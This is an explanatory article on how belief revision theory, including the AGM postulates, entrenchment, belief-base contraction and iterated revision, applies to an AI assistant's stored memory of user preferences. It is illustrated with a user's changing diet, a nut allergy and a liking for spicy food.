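# Belief revision principles for updating an assistant's memory of user preferences

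## Preference memories and the theory of belief revision

A preference memory is a collection of stored entries about what a user likes, wants or refuses, which an AI assistant consults in later conversations. Belief revision, a field shared by philosophy, logic and computer science, studies how an agent should change its beliefs when new information arrives, especially when that information contradicts something the agent already believes. An assistant with a preference memory faces this problem when users change their diets, make exceptions, misspeak or take things back, because it must decide what to do with the entry it already holds. Since 1985, logicians have proposed conditions, called postulates, that every rational change of belief should satisfy. They had idealised reasoners in mind, and it is far from obvious that the postulates also apply to stored notes about a user's preferences.

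### How an assistant keeps a preference memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and last month's conversation has usually dropped out of it. Systems with a memory get around this by writing things down. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the usual routine. The system extracts facts, preferences and events from a conversation, stores them as entries, organizes and corrects the entries, and retrieves them when they become relevant. After extracting a statement about a preference, the system matches it to stored entries and decides what to change.

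In extraction, a language model reads a conversation and writes short statements about the user. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) includes one set of instructions for this. The model must word each fact so that it makes sense without the surrounding conversation, and label it as an event, preference, relationship, plan, personal detail or opinion. The label matters because "I'd like a steak tonight" could be read as a plan or a preference. AWS offers a memory type for preferences alone. Google Cloud's *Generate memories*, the documentation of a commercial memory service, counts "stated or implied likes, dislikes, preferred styles, or patterns" as user preferences, so an entry may be the model's guess rather than something the user said outright.

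The system then looks for stored entries on the same subject, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, describes how coarse the match should be as a central challenge. If matching is too fine, the system doesn't connect "I eat meat again" with "user is vegetarian" and keeps both. If it is too coarse, the system groups a nut allergy with every remark about food, and a careless merge can delete the allergy.

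Next comes the decision. In the instructions from *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, the model sees the new fact beside the similar entries and picks one of three commands: ADD, which creates an entry, UPDATE, which supersedes an existing one, or NOOP, which changes nothing. None of the three removes an entry without putting another in its place. (UPDATE in capitals is a software command. Logicians reserve the word update for a narrower idea, a change of belief because the world has changed.)

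Some systems also maintain their memory between conversations. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a system that writes to memory only once every few sessions to reduce costs, so a correction may not take effect for a while. Whenever fifty new facts have accumulated, a model merges groups of similar ones into single entries. Each merged entry is a derived entry, meaning that the system inferred or summarised it from other entries and the user never stated it. If the user later retracts one of the statements behind it, the derived entry may need to change too.

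When the user asks for something, the system retrieves the entries closest to the request and passes them to the model. Entries it fails to retrieve have no effect on the answer. If it retrieves two contradictory entries, the model has to resolve the contradiction while answering, because the earlier steps did not.

### Five statements from one user

Suppose that one user makes the following statements, in this order, over some months.

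- S1: "I'm vegetarian and allergic to nuts."
- S2: "I like spicy food."
- S3: "Book a steakhouse for Friday, my boss is choosing."
- S4: "I eat meat again."
- S5: "Forget what I said about spicy food, I never liked it."

S1 states two different kinds of fact. The diet is a choice that the user may drop, but the allergy is not, and a mistake about the allergy can put someone in hospital. A system can store these facts together or as separate entries, and the difference matters when only one of them stops being true.

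The liking for spicy food in S2 is independent of both, so the system should add it and change nothing else. But the matching step may well retrieve the diet entry, since it also concerns food, so even here the system has to recognise that the two don't conflict.

The steakhouse request probably doesn't contradict the user's vegetarian diet, because the boss is choosing the restaurant and a vegetarian can eat the side dishes. A system that records "user likes steakhouses" has wrongly inferred a general preference from one evening, and a system that overwrites the diet entry has made a worse mistake. Ignoring the diet would also be a mistake, because a good assistant might check whether the menu has anything for a vegetarian.

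"I eat meat again" does contradict S1, but it doesn't show that S1 was false. The user was vegetarian when they said so and has since stopped, and "again" implies that they ate meat before that. However the assistant changes the diet entry, it has to keep the allergy in memory.

S5 contains an instruction, "Forget what I said", and a claim, "I never liked it". Following the instruction would remove an entry and leave the assistant with no view about spice. The claim means that S2 was wrong from the start and that the opposite is true. If the assistant acts only on the instruction, it could still guess from a run of bookings at Thai restaurants that the user likes spicy food, and store the same error again.

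### Belief revision on two yes/no questions

When logicians' talk of belief is applied to an assistant, what it "believes" can simply mean what its stored entries imply. Suppose there are only two questions, whether the user is vegetarian and whether the user likes spicy food. There are then four possible situations: veg/spicy, veg/mild, meat/spicy and meat/mild, where "mild" means not liking spicy food. An agent believes a statement when it has ruled out every situation in which the statement is false. After S1 and S2, the assistant has ruled out every situation except veg/spicy.

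The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, last revised July 2026) describes three basic kinds of belief change. Expansion adds a belief without checking for conflict. Contraction removes a belief without adding its negation. Revision adds a belief while keeping the full set of beliefs consistent.

| Change | Open before | Open after | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
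| Expansion by "likes spicy food" | veg/spicy, veg/mild | veg/spicy | vegetarian, likes spicy food |
| Contraction by "likes spicy food" | veg/spicy | veg/spicy, veg/mild | vegetarian, no view about spice |
| Revision by "eats meat" | veg/spicy | meat/spicy | eats meat, likes spicy food |

Expansion adds a new statement p to the agent's set of beliefs K and takes all the logical consequences (Cn) of the result, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Each expansion rules out the situations in which p is false, which works as long as at least one situation remains. If the assistant expands by "eats meat" when veg/spicy is the only situation left, none remains, and in classical logic every statement then follows.

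In contraction, the assistant readmits situations it had ruled out. To stop believing that the user likes spicy food, it must readmit at least one situation in which the user does not. Logically, this could be either veg/mild or meat/mild. Readmitting veg/mild leaves the belief about diet unchanged. Readmitting meat/mild instead would put the diet in doubt as well, and would leave the assistant with the odd belief that the user is vegetarian exactly if the user likes spicy food.

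The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two operations: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The agent first contracts by the negation of the new statement, then expands by the statement itself. For S4, the assistant gives up "vegetarian", which makes meat/spicy possible again, and then adds "eats meat", which rules out veg/spicy. The assistant still believes that the user likes spicy food.

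It survives only because the assistant reopened meat/spicy and not meat/mild. In the theory, this choice depends on a plausibility order, which ranks the situations from most to least plausible. In this example, veg/spicy ranks highest, veg/mild and meat/spicy tie below it, and meat/mild ranks last. To revise by a statement, the agent moves to the highest-ranked situations in which the statement is true. To contract by a statement, it keeps the situations already open and adds the highest-ranked ones in which the statement is false. These rules make precise the principle of minimal change, that an agent should not give up beliefs unnecessarily.

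Other rankings give other results. If meat/mild ranked above meat/spicy, then on hearing "I eat meat again" the assistant would also conclude that the user no longer liked spicy food. That could be reasonable if the assistant had associated the user's taste for spice with vegetarian curries. If the two situations ranked equally, the assistant would no longer have a belief about whether the user liked spicy food. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) credits Grove in 1988 and Katsuno and Mendelzon in 1991 with showing that an operation satisfies the full set of postulates exactly when, for each state of belief, some ranking of this kind produces it. The postulates therefore require a ranking but don't specify which one. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, count obtaining such rankings among the main obstacles to using the theory, since it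 offers little guidance on how to get them from users or data. An assistant's memory does not normally contain such a ranking either.

The dialogue also requires more than one revision. After S4 has moved the assistant to meat/spicy, the outcome of revising by S5 depends on a new ranking with meat/spicy on top. How to rank the other three situations below it is the problem of iterated revision, in which the ranking itself has to change with each revision.

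The distinction between belief sets and belief bases matters for anything that runs on a computer. A belief set is everything an agent believes, including all logical consequences. Our two questions allow sixteen statements that differ in meaning, and eight of them are true in veg/spicy, including some of little use, such as "the user is vegetarian or dislikes spicy food". Each can be rephrased in infinitely many ways, so a belief set contains infinitely many sentences. A belief base is the finite list of statements that the agent stores, without their consequences. A preference memory is a belief base, whereas the classic theory is about belief sets.

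The wording of a base can change the outcome. In teaching slides from the University of Freiburg, Nebel, Wölfl and Hué ask what happens when an agent learns that a is false, depending on whether it has stored a and b separately or as the single statement "a and b". The two bases give the same belief set but are different lists, and S1 is an example. If "vegetarian" and "allergic to nuts" are separate entries, S4 removes the diet and leaves the allergy. If the whole sentence is one entry, removing the diet also removes the allergy.

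A subtler example, adapted here to food, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One base contains "vegetarian" and "likes spicy food"; another contains "vegetarian" and "likes spicy food if and only if vegetarian". Both imply the same things. But if we remove "vegetarian" from each and add "eats meat", the first still implies that the user likes spicy food, while the second implies that they don't. Beliefs that are only derived from a base are lost when the entries supporting them are removed. This works less well for a memory system that stores its own summaries, because a summary saved as an entry can remain after its support is gone.

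### From Doyle to Darwiche and Pearl

The theory of belief revision grew out of programming and philosophy at about the same time. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for each belief so that when they drop one, they can find what depends on it. Meanwhile, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were studying how legal codes change, and Peter Gärdenfors was working on conditional sentences. The three published *On the logic of theory change* together in 1985, and the postulates for contraction and revision in that tradition are called AGM after their initials. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991 that these postulates suit new information about an unchanging world but not news that the world has changed. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for repeated revision, because the original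 ones barely constrained how one revision should affect the next.

### A preference and a belief about a preference

The theory of belief revision concerns statements that are true or false. A taste for chillies is not itself true or false, but the assistant stores the statement "The user has a taste for chillies", which is. On this reading, a preference memory holds beliefs about preferences, and the theory applies to it, at least in principle. Giurca, Schmitt and Baier took a similar approach in 2012 to conjoint analysis, a market research method that uses survey answers to fit a model of what people want. They proposed treating those answers as beliefs open to revision rather than as trusted knowledge, because people's preferences change and are sometimes incomplete or inconsistent.

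One could also treat the entries as actual preferences, a ranking of outcomes that the assistant adopts and acts on. The theory's sentences then become comparisons of the form "p is at least as good as q", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AGM model seems to need some modification to fit them.

A change in what someone wants can have several causes. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change* (2008), start with a diner who wants the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants it. The diner ranked fresh sushi above none, and none above old sushi, both before and after the news, so only a belief about the fish changed. In their next case, someone wants to go for a walk until it starts to rain. Here the world changed, and again the ranking did not. In their mustard case, which they take from earlier work, someone tires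 of a favourite brand and comes to like another, so the taste itself has changed.

The steakhouse request resembles the sushi and rain cases, because Friday's circumstances are unusual and nothing suggests that the user's ranking of meals has changed. "I eat meat again" is closer to the mustard case. S5 matches none of these cases, because the user says they never liked spicy food. The change is in the assistant's belief, which was false all along.

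Lang and van der Torre let the modeller decide whether a person whose tastes change is part of the changing world. For an assistant the choice is easy, because the user is the part of the world that a preference memory describes. When the user's habits change, the world has changed, so the assistant needs the operation that Katsuno and Mendelzon call update in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. Revision and update can lead to different conclusions from the same sentence. Suppose an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. If it is told that the book is there, it should revise its beliefs and conclude that the magazine is not. If it is told instead that someone has since put a book on the table, it should update its beliefs and conclude nothing about the magazine.

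By this test, S5 calls for revision and S4 for update. Katsuno and Mendelzon hold that the AGM postulates need drastic modification before they describe update. So the theory applies to preference memories, but the AGM postulates, its best-known part, were designed for corrections, and much of what users tell an assistant is about changes.

### Five views and four disputes

There are five competing views on how a preference memory should handle such statements. Some would treat the AGM postulates as a specification, so a memory that violates one is defective. Those who follow Darwiche and Pearl consider single-step rules too weak for a memory that changes repeatedly, and want rules for how the plausibility order carries over from one revision to the next. Theorists of preference change think wants differ enough from beliefs to need a separate theory. Others would date preferences instead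 of correcting them, for example in an append-only memory, which adds new entries and never overwrites or deletes old ones during normal use. Many builders of working systems use simple rules, such as letting the newest value fill a slot (a named attribute like "diet" that holds one current value), and leave the rest to the language model's judgement.

Four points are in dispute. The first, which testing can settle, is which of the postulates existing memory systems satisfy. The second is whether a memory should always accept the newest statement, as the AGM postulate called Success requires, or may reject part or all of it, which logicians call non-prioritised revision. The third is what a system should delete when a user retracts a statement: the entry alone, everything the system derived from it, or every trace that the user ever said it. The fourth is whether a system can tell that two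 statements conflict. The postulates assume it can, but a language model may misjudge whether "Book a steakhouse for Friday" conflicts with an earlier statement.

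## The case for the AGM postulates as a specification

When a developer replaces the language model behind an assistant's memory or rewrites its instructions, the memory may start to treat corrections differently. The developer can't detect this by reading the new instructions, and a few good conversations are weak evidence that nothing has changed. Advocates of using the AGM postulates as a specification want to define how a memory should behave through conditions that refer only to what its entries implied before, what the user said, and what its entries imply now. A developer can test any system against such conditions, whether it uses hand-written rules or a model's judgement.

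Gärdenfors (1992), a founder of the AGM approach, argues in *Belief Revision* that a computer scientist ultimately wants an algorithm, but nobody can judge whether it succeeds without first deciding what an appropriate revision is. The postulates supply that standard. Almeida and Casals describe the resulting operations as "black boxes", because the postulates govern their behaviour regardless of implementation. People and programs often fall short of the standard, but its defenders don't count that against it. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, answers real-world counterexamples by calling those revisions irrational. A developer can similarly treat two contradictory diets in an assistant's memory as a bug, even if such bugs are common.

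*AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) describes three principles behind the postulates, in order of priority. The agent accepts the new information, avoids contradictions unless the new information is itself contradictory, and otherwise preserves its earlier beliefs. The paper adds a slightly more controversial principle, that only the meaning of the information should matter and not its wording. The reason to preserve old beliefs is that information usually takes effort to acquire, as Gärdenfors points out. When a preference memory loses information, the user has to repeat it.

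### Eight conditions and the faults they rule out

In the table, K is everything the stored entries imply, p and q are statements the user might make, K + p is expansion, and K * p is revision. The formulas follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The agent believes whatever follows from its revised beliefs. |
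| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new statement. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent believes nothing beyond its old beliefs, the new statement and what follows from them. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the new statement contradicts nothing, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Only a self-contradictory statement can make the beliefs contradictory. |
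| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | Two wordings of the same content have the same effect. |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together yields no belief that learning p and then adding q would not. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the result of learning p, learning both together loses nothing that learning p and then adding q would keep. |

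No finite list contains all its own consequences, so closure can only apply to what the assistant acts on. If the entries imply that the user is allergic to nuts and the assistant still suggests marzipan, which contains almonds, it has violated closure. A memory violates Success if it responds to "I eat meat again" with NOOP and the assistant goes on searching for vegetarian restaurants. (Whether every statement deserves this treatment is a dispute of its own.)

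Inclusion allows an update to add only what follows from the new statement and the existing memory together. "Book a steakhouse for Friday, my boss is choosing" doesn't imply that the user likes steakhouses, even when combined with everything else in memory, so a memory that records that preference has added too much. Under Vacuity, a new statement that is consistent with the existing memory must not cause anything to be deleted. "I like spicy food" contradicts nothing in S1, so a memory that deletes the nut allergy when storing this preference is defective, and so is one that deletes the diet because both entries concern food.

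Inclusion and vacuity don't constrain revision when p contradicts K, as "I eat meat again" contradicts "vegetarian". The expansion K + p then contains every sentence in the language, so inclusion excludes nothing, and vacuity applies only when p is consistent with K.

A memory that stores both "vegetarian" and "eats meat", without marking either as expired, violates consistency. The assistant's answers then depend on which entry the search retrieves.

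Extensionality requires logically equivalent messages, such as "I'm vegetarian and allergic to nuts" and "I'm allergic to nuts and vegetarian", to have the same effect. Most paraphrases aren't logically equivalent. For example, "I eat meat again" implies that the user ate it at some earlier time, while "I'm not vegetarian" does not. But Gärdenfors derives a broader test from the full set of postulates: K * p = K * q exactly when the agent would conclude q on learning p, and p on learning q. If an assistant told "I eat meat now" would conclude that the user has stopped being vegetarian, and vice versa, then the two messages must leave its memory implying the same things.

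The last two postulates concern whether statements arrive together or one at a time. Suppose a user writes, "I eat meat again, and I've moved to Leeds". The memory violates superexpansion if it infers that the move caused the change of diet, when it wouldn't have inferred this from the two halves in turn. It violates subexpansion if the model rewrites the whole profile in response and drops a nut allergy that would have survived the two halves in turn. A memory that writes only once every few sessions regularly has to process several statements together, and its contents shouldn't depend on where one batch ends and the next begins. Gärdenfors justifies both conditions by arguing that the smallest change that takes in p and q should be the smallest change that takes in p, followed by simply adding q, provided that q still fits. Camargo notes that inclusion and vacuity are special cases of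 the two. If p is true in every situation, learning it changes nothing, and the formulas for p ∧ q become those for q alone.

Extensionality, superexpansion and subexpansion are practical to test because each compares two runs from the same stored entries, so a developer can detect a fault without first deciding what the right memory would have been. The theory assumes that K and p determine one result, which Gärdenfors admits is a strong assumption. But a language model that samples its words at random may produce different results from the same message, so a tester has to count how often the results differ and compare that with how often they differ when the wording stays the same.

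### Removal, then addition

Gärdenfors reports a theorem that revision defined by the Levi identity, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, satisfies the first six postulates if the removal step meets a few conditions. The set left after removal must contain all its own logical consequences and nothing that wasn't already in K. Removing a statement must leave K unchanged if K didn't contain it, and must eliminate it if K did, unless it is a logical truth. Removing equivalent statements must give the same result. If removal also meets two conditions on conjunctions, revision satisfies superexpansion and subexpansion too. The theorem doesn't require the disputed Recovery postulate, under which removing a belief and adding it back restores everything. A developer who builds revision this way can therefore concentrate on testing the removal step.

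Conversely, the Harper identity, K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * ¬p), defines removal in terms of revision. After removing p, an assistant keeps only the current beliefs that it would still hold on learning ¬p. If it believes that the user is vegetarian and likes spicy food, and would still believe the user is vegetarian on learning that they don't like spicy food, then removing the belief about spicy food leaves it believing that the user is vegetarian, with no view on whether they like spicy food.

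### What the postulates amount to

The eight conditions are awkward to check one by one, but together they are equivalent to requiring that revision choose by a plausibility order. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) proved this in *Propositional Knowledge Base Revision and Minimal Change* for memories that concern a fixed, finite number of yes/no questions. A single sentence can express everything such a memory implies. With that representation, closure no longer needs stating and inclusion merges with vacuity, leaving six conditions.

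Falakh and colleagues give the theorem in a precise form. Assign to each belief state K a ranking of all the possible situations, from most to least plausible. Ties are allowed, but any two situations must be comparable and the comparisons must be transitive. The assignment is faithful if three conditions hold:

- the situations compatible with K all tie;
- each of them ranks strictly above every situation that K rules out;
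- logically equivalent versions of K receive the same ranking.

For every operation that satisfies the postulates, some faithful assignment produces it by the rule [K * p] = min([p], ≤K). Here [p] is the set of situations in which p is true, ≤K is the ranking for K, and min selects the most plausible members of the set. In the finite case, every faithful assignment also yields an operation that satisfies the postulates.

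Suppose the two questions are diet and nut allergy. After S1, the assistant has ruled out every situation except "vegetarian, allergic". Because people change their diets more often than they lose an allergy, suppose the assistant ranks the four situations as below, with 0 the most plausible.

| Situation | Rank | Is "eats meat" true? | Status after S4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vegetarian, allergic | 0 | no | ruled out |
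| eats meat, allergic | 1 | yes | open |
| vegetarian, not allergic | 2 | no | ruled out |
| eats meat, not allergic | 3 | yes | ruled out |

When the user says "I eat meat again", the assistant sets aside the two situations in which that is false, leaving ranks 1 and 3. It opens rank 1, the more plausible of these, and now believes that the user eats meat and is allergic to nuts. Under the Levi identity, the assistant reopens rank 1 and then rules out rank 0, which gives the same result. S4 strictly calls for update rather than revision, but the two give the same answer when only one situation was open beforehand and the ranking is the same.

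The theorem also helps in finding faults, because a set of choices can be wrong together even if each looks reasonable. Consider a memory that starts from S1 and behaves as follows:

- Told "I eat meat", it concludes that the user eats meat and is not allergic.
- Told "I'm not allergic", it concludes that the user is still vegetarian.
- Told "exactly one of those two things is still true", it concludes that the user eats meat and is allergic.

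The first choice puts rank 3 of the table above rank 1, the second puts rank 2 above rank 3, and the third puts rank 1 above rank 2. No ranking is consistent with all three choices, so the memory violates the postulates whatever the right ranking is.

This carries over to a working memory only within limits. Falakh and colleagues show that the theorem in this form fails once the number of questions is infinite. Even a memory that covers twenty yes/no questions has 1,048,576 possible situations, and one that covers forty has about a trillion, so writing the ranking out as a table is impractical. Their generalisation covers every logic with a classical semantics, but not default logic and similar formalisms, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion without contradicting any premise. Many preferences work this way. For example, learning that a user wants a window seat on Tuesday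 doesn't contradict "usually wants an aisle seat".

### Ranking beliefs by how reluctantly they go

A memory stores statements, so a ranking of statements may be easier to work with than a ranking of situations. Epistemic entrenchment ranks beliefs by how reluctantly the agent gives them up. According to Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, one belief is more entrenched than another if the agent, on learning that they can't both be true, keeps the first and drops the second. Suppose the user says, "One of the two things you have on file about me is out of date." In the table above, this excludes only rank 0, and the best remaining situation is rank 1, so the assistant drops the diet and keeps the allergy, which is therefore the more entrenched belief.

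Gärdenfors sets out five conditions on such a ranking. It must be transitive. If p implies q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, because giving up q means giving up p as well. For example, "allergic to almonds" is at least as entrenched as "allergic to all nuts". Giving up "p and q" means giving up p or q, so the conjunction is as entrenched as the weaker of the two. Statements the agent doesn't believe come at the bottom, and only logical truths come at the top. Any ranking that meets these conditions can be used to construct a removal operation that satisfies all the AGM postulates for contraction, and the ranking can be recovered from any such operation.

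Gärdenfors reports Rott's simple rule for revising by p: keep only the beliefs that are more entrenched than ¬p, then add p. Suppose an assistant believes that the user is vegetarian and likes spicy food, holds both beliefs equally firmly, and considers a meat-eater who dislikes spice the least plausible possibility. When the user says "I eat meat again", the rule discards both beliefs. But it keeps "the user is vegetarian or likes spicy food", which is also in the belief set and is more entrenched than either part. Together with "the user eats meat", this implies that the user likes spicy food, so that belief returns. No memory system stores sentences like that, so a developer who applied the rule directly to the stored entries would lose the liking for spice.

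### Postulates for a stored list

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reworked the theory for belief bases. He started from partial meet contraction, a method that Alchourrón and colleagues introduced in 1985. To make a memory stop implying p, the method finds the largest parts of the memory that don't imply p, selects the best of them, and keeps what the selected parts have in common. A program can do this with a list, but not with an infinite belief set.

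Suppose that a memory contains "allergic to nuts" and three other entries:

- (a) The user is vegetarian.
- (b) Bruno's has no dishes without meat.
- (c) Bruno's fries everything in beef fat.

The user now says that Bruno's is fine, so the memory must stop implying that the user can't eat there. Entry (a) implies this when combined with either (b) or (c). The largest subsets of the list that don't imply it are the list without (a) and the list without (b) and (c). The update can select one of these subsets, or select both and keep only the entries they share. It therefore removes (a), or (b) and (c), or all three, but keeps the allergy in every case.

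Hansson showed that four postulates characterise this method. The first two are familiar. The method must remove the statement unless it is a logical truth, and it must add nothing new. The third, relevance, limits which other entries it may drop. If A is the list, and an entry q is in A but not in A ÷ p, then there must be some A′ with A ÷ p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A such that A′ doesn't imply p but A′ together with q does. So a memory may drop an entry only if putting it back, perhaps along with other dropped entries, would make the list imply p. The fourth, uniformity, requires the same result for p and q if exactly the same subsets of the list imply each of them.

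A related method, kernel contraction, removes at least one entry from every kernel, meaning every minimal set of entries that together imply p. In the example, the kernels are (a) with (b) and (a) with (c). *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) gives the same postulates for this method, except that core-retainment replaces relevance. Core-retainment is weaker because it does not require A′ to contain everything that survived. It lets the memory drop (a) and (c) while keeping (b), since (c) belonged to a kernel. Relevance forbids this because, once (a) is gone, keeping (c) would not make the memory imply p. Core-retainment still protects the nut allergy, which belongs to no kernel.

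For S4, storing preferences as separate entries has a considerable advantage over a closed belief set. If the entries are "vegetarian", "allergic to nuts" and "likes spicy food", only the first implies "vegetarian". When the memory gives up "vegetarian", it can keep only one largest set of entries, so it needs no ranking to choose between alternatives. Under both relevance and core-retainment, it must keep the other two entries.

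A list can also be temporarily inconsistent and still be repaired, because contradictory lists can differ from each other. Contradictory belief sets are all the same set, the one that contains every sentence, so an agent that adds a conflicting statement before removing the old one can't recover what it believed before. With a list, the agent can reverse the steps of the Levi identity by adding the new statement first and then removing its negation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls external revision. This suits a memory that saves statements during a conversation and cleans up afterwards, although an assistant that answers a question before the cleanup will see both entries.

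Hansson's version satisfies only part of the wording principle. Uniformity ensures that two logically equivalent new statements remove the same entries, but the wording of the old entries now matters. Relevance doesn't protect an allergy stored in the same sentence as the diet, so the protection depends on how well the extraction step separates the two.

### Perfect reasoners and missing sources

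Critics have long objected that closure describes a perfect logician. Almeida and Casals list this among the theory's main limitations, along with computation time. They point out that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Isaac Levi answers the first objection by saying that a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, and nobody lives up to all their commitments. This answer suits an assistant rather well. A user who has told it about a nut allergy is entitled to expect it to rule out marzipan, even if nobody wrote "no marzipan" in the memory. On computation time, Gärdenfors cites Bernhard Nebel's finding that, among the methods Nebel studied for revising lists, those that satisfied all the postulates were no harder than ordinary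 logical deduction.

This argument supports closure as a standard for judging answers but gives little help in meeting it. A tester can check only a sample of a memory's consequences. Vacuity has the same problem, though less obviously, because the system must establish that the new statement contradicts nothing in memory, including anything that follows from several entries combined.

Another complaint is that the theory doesn't record where a belief came from. In the belief set K, something the user said outright has the same standing as something the model guessed from a few restaurant bookings. Camargo points out that after revising by p, the agent believes p but not "someone informed me that p". A request like "Forget what I said about spicy food" refers to an event of this kind, which the theory leaves out.

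Gärdenfors made this choice deliberately. On the foundations theory, an agent should keep track of its reasons and drop any belief that has lost them. Gärdenfors preferred the coherence theory, which judges a belief by how it fits with the rest, regardless of where it came from. Jon Doyle, who had built programs that track reasons, replied that Gärdenfors had exaggerated the contrast, and that recording reasons is the most direct way to make the coherence approach computable. A defender of the postulates can accept most of this. A stored list already separates what the system holds in its own right from what merely follows from it. The system may also attach a source to every entry and use it in the ranking, so that it drops its own guesses before it drops what the user said. The eight postulates permit all of this but don't require it, so a system can satisfy them and still be unable to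 explain to a user why it holds a particular belief.

### Too many operations pass

The most damaging objection is that some terrible memories satisfy all eight postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which K * p is simple expansion when p is consistent with K, and otherwise just Cn({p}), the new statement and its consequences. A memory that followed this rule would respond to "I eat meat again" by discarding the nut allergy, the liking for spicy food and everything else it had recorded. The representation theorem shows why the postulates allow this. If the three situations that the assistant has ruled out in the table for S1 are given the same rank, the ranking is still faithful. But "I eat meat again" then makes both situations in which the user eats meat possible, so the assistant no longer has a view about the allergy.

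Rott calls such revisions amnesic and concludes that the postulates never really required minimal change. Only inclusion and vacuity can be read as requiring it, and neither constrains the revision when the new statement contradicts the old beliefs, which is the case that matters. Minimal change is also hard to add as a requirement. Suppose the assistant believes "vegetarian" and "allergic", and compare two outcomes of S4: "eats meat, allergic" and "eats meat, no view on the allergy". The second loses a belief that the first keeps, but the first adds a belief that the second lacks, "eats meat and is allergic", so neither set of changes contains the other. Rott proves that this happens with any two consistent, logically closed ways of accepting a statement that contradicts the old beliefs. Comparing the sets of changed beliefs therefore never shows one to be smaller.

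The maxim that the least entrenched belief should go fares no better. In a food version of Rott's example, an assistant believes "the user likes spicy food" and, more firmly, "if the user likes spicy food, the user is vegetarian". Together these imply that the user is vegetarian. When the user says "I eat meat", the standard construction can keep the belief about spicy food and drop the firmer conditional, because the choice depends on how firmly the assistant holds certain combinations of beliefs, in this case "if the user eats meat, the user likes spicy food". So a memory system that gives each entry an importance score and deletes the lowest-scoring entry in a conflict is not carrying out AGM revision, even if its developers describe it that way.

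Rott criticizes what theorists have said about their own theories, without claiming that agents should not be conservative. Gärdenfors had already accepted that the postulates don't single out one revision and considered this "as it should be", since logic alone can't determine whether a diet or an allergy is more likely to have changed. That seems right, since a developer who wants allergies to outlast tastes must specify that, and the postulates allow it. But this reply defends the postulates only as minimum requirements. A developer who specified only the eight postulates would have to accept the amnesic memory as correct.

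Two additions fix the worst of this. Hansson's relevance condition rules out the amnesic memory wherever the entries are separate. Rohit Parikh proposed a similar safeguard for closed belief sets in 1999. If the beliefs divide into parts that share no basic vocabulary, a statement about one part should leave the others unchanged. Later work has shown that this is compatible with the AGM postulates. News about diet, allergies or spice would then leave beliefs about the other two unchanged. The safeguard no longer applies when an entry connects two subjects. After the user says "I only like spicy food in vegetarian curries", diet and spice belong to the same part, and news about one may legitimately change beliefs about the other.

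So the specification worth defending consists of the eight postulates, a relevance condition and an explicit ranking for the conflicts that remain, such as the one about Bruno's. The ranking is hard to specify because, although a developer can rank medical facts above tastes, they have no obvious way to decide whether this user's diet is more settled than their opinion of a restaurant. The assistant will also need a new ranking after every revision. Jin and Thielscher, in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, find the standard postulates too permissive even with Darwiche and Pearl's additions for repeated revision, since an agent may still cancel everything it has newly learned as soon as one fact contradicts it.

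## The case for rules about repeated revision

An assistant that serves one user for years may revise its memory hundreds of times, and each revision starts from the result of the last one. The AGM postulates govern one step at a time. They restrict what the assistant may believe after hearing "I eat meat again", but hardly restrict how it reacts to the next statement.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argue in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that this leaves an agent's conditional beliefs unprotected. A conditional belief concerns what the agent would conclude if it learned something else. For example, an assistant that believes its user is vegetarian may also believe that, if the user turned out to eat meat, they would still like spicy food. A faulty revision can destroy that conditional belief without changing any stored entry. Nobody notices until the user gives up vegetarianism,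 perhaps two years later, and the assistant also stops believing that they like spicy food.

### What one revision leaves open

When an assistant revises by a statement p, the AGM postulates fix only the top of the new plausibility order, which is the set of most plausible situations in which p is true. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, point out that the rest of the order is unconstrained. Suppose veg/spicy is on top. The postulates allow all thirteen possible rankings of the other three situations, counting ties. If the user then says "I eat meat again", five of these rankings lead the assistant to conclude that the user likes spicy food, five that the user doesn't, and three support neither conclusion.

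An assistant's current beliefs don't always determine how it should revise them. Suppose two users have each told their assistant something about meat. The first assistant believes "if the user eats meat, the user likes spicy food", and the second believes "if the user eats meat, the user dislikes spicy food". Both users then say that they are vegetarian. In classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so "vegetarian" implies both conditionals, and the two assistants now believe exactly the same things. If both users later start eating meat, the assistants ought to reach opposite conclusions about spice. They can't if each ranking is tied to a set of beliefs, as in Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem, because assistants with the same beliefs would then always react alike.

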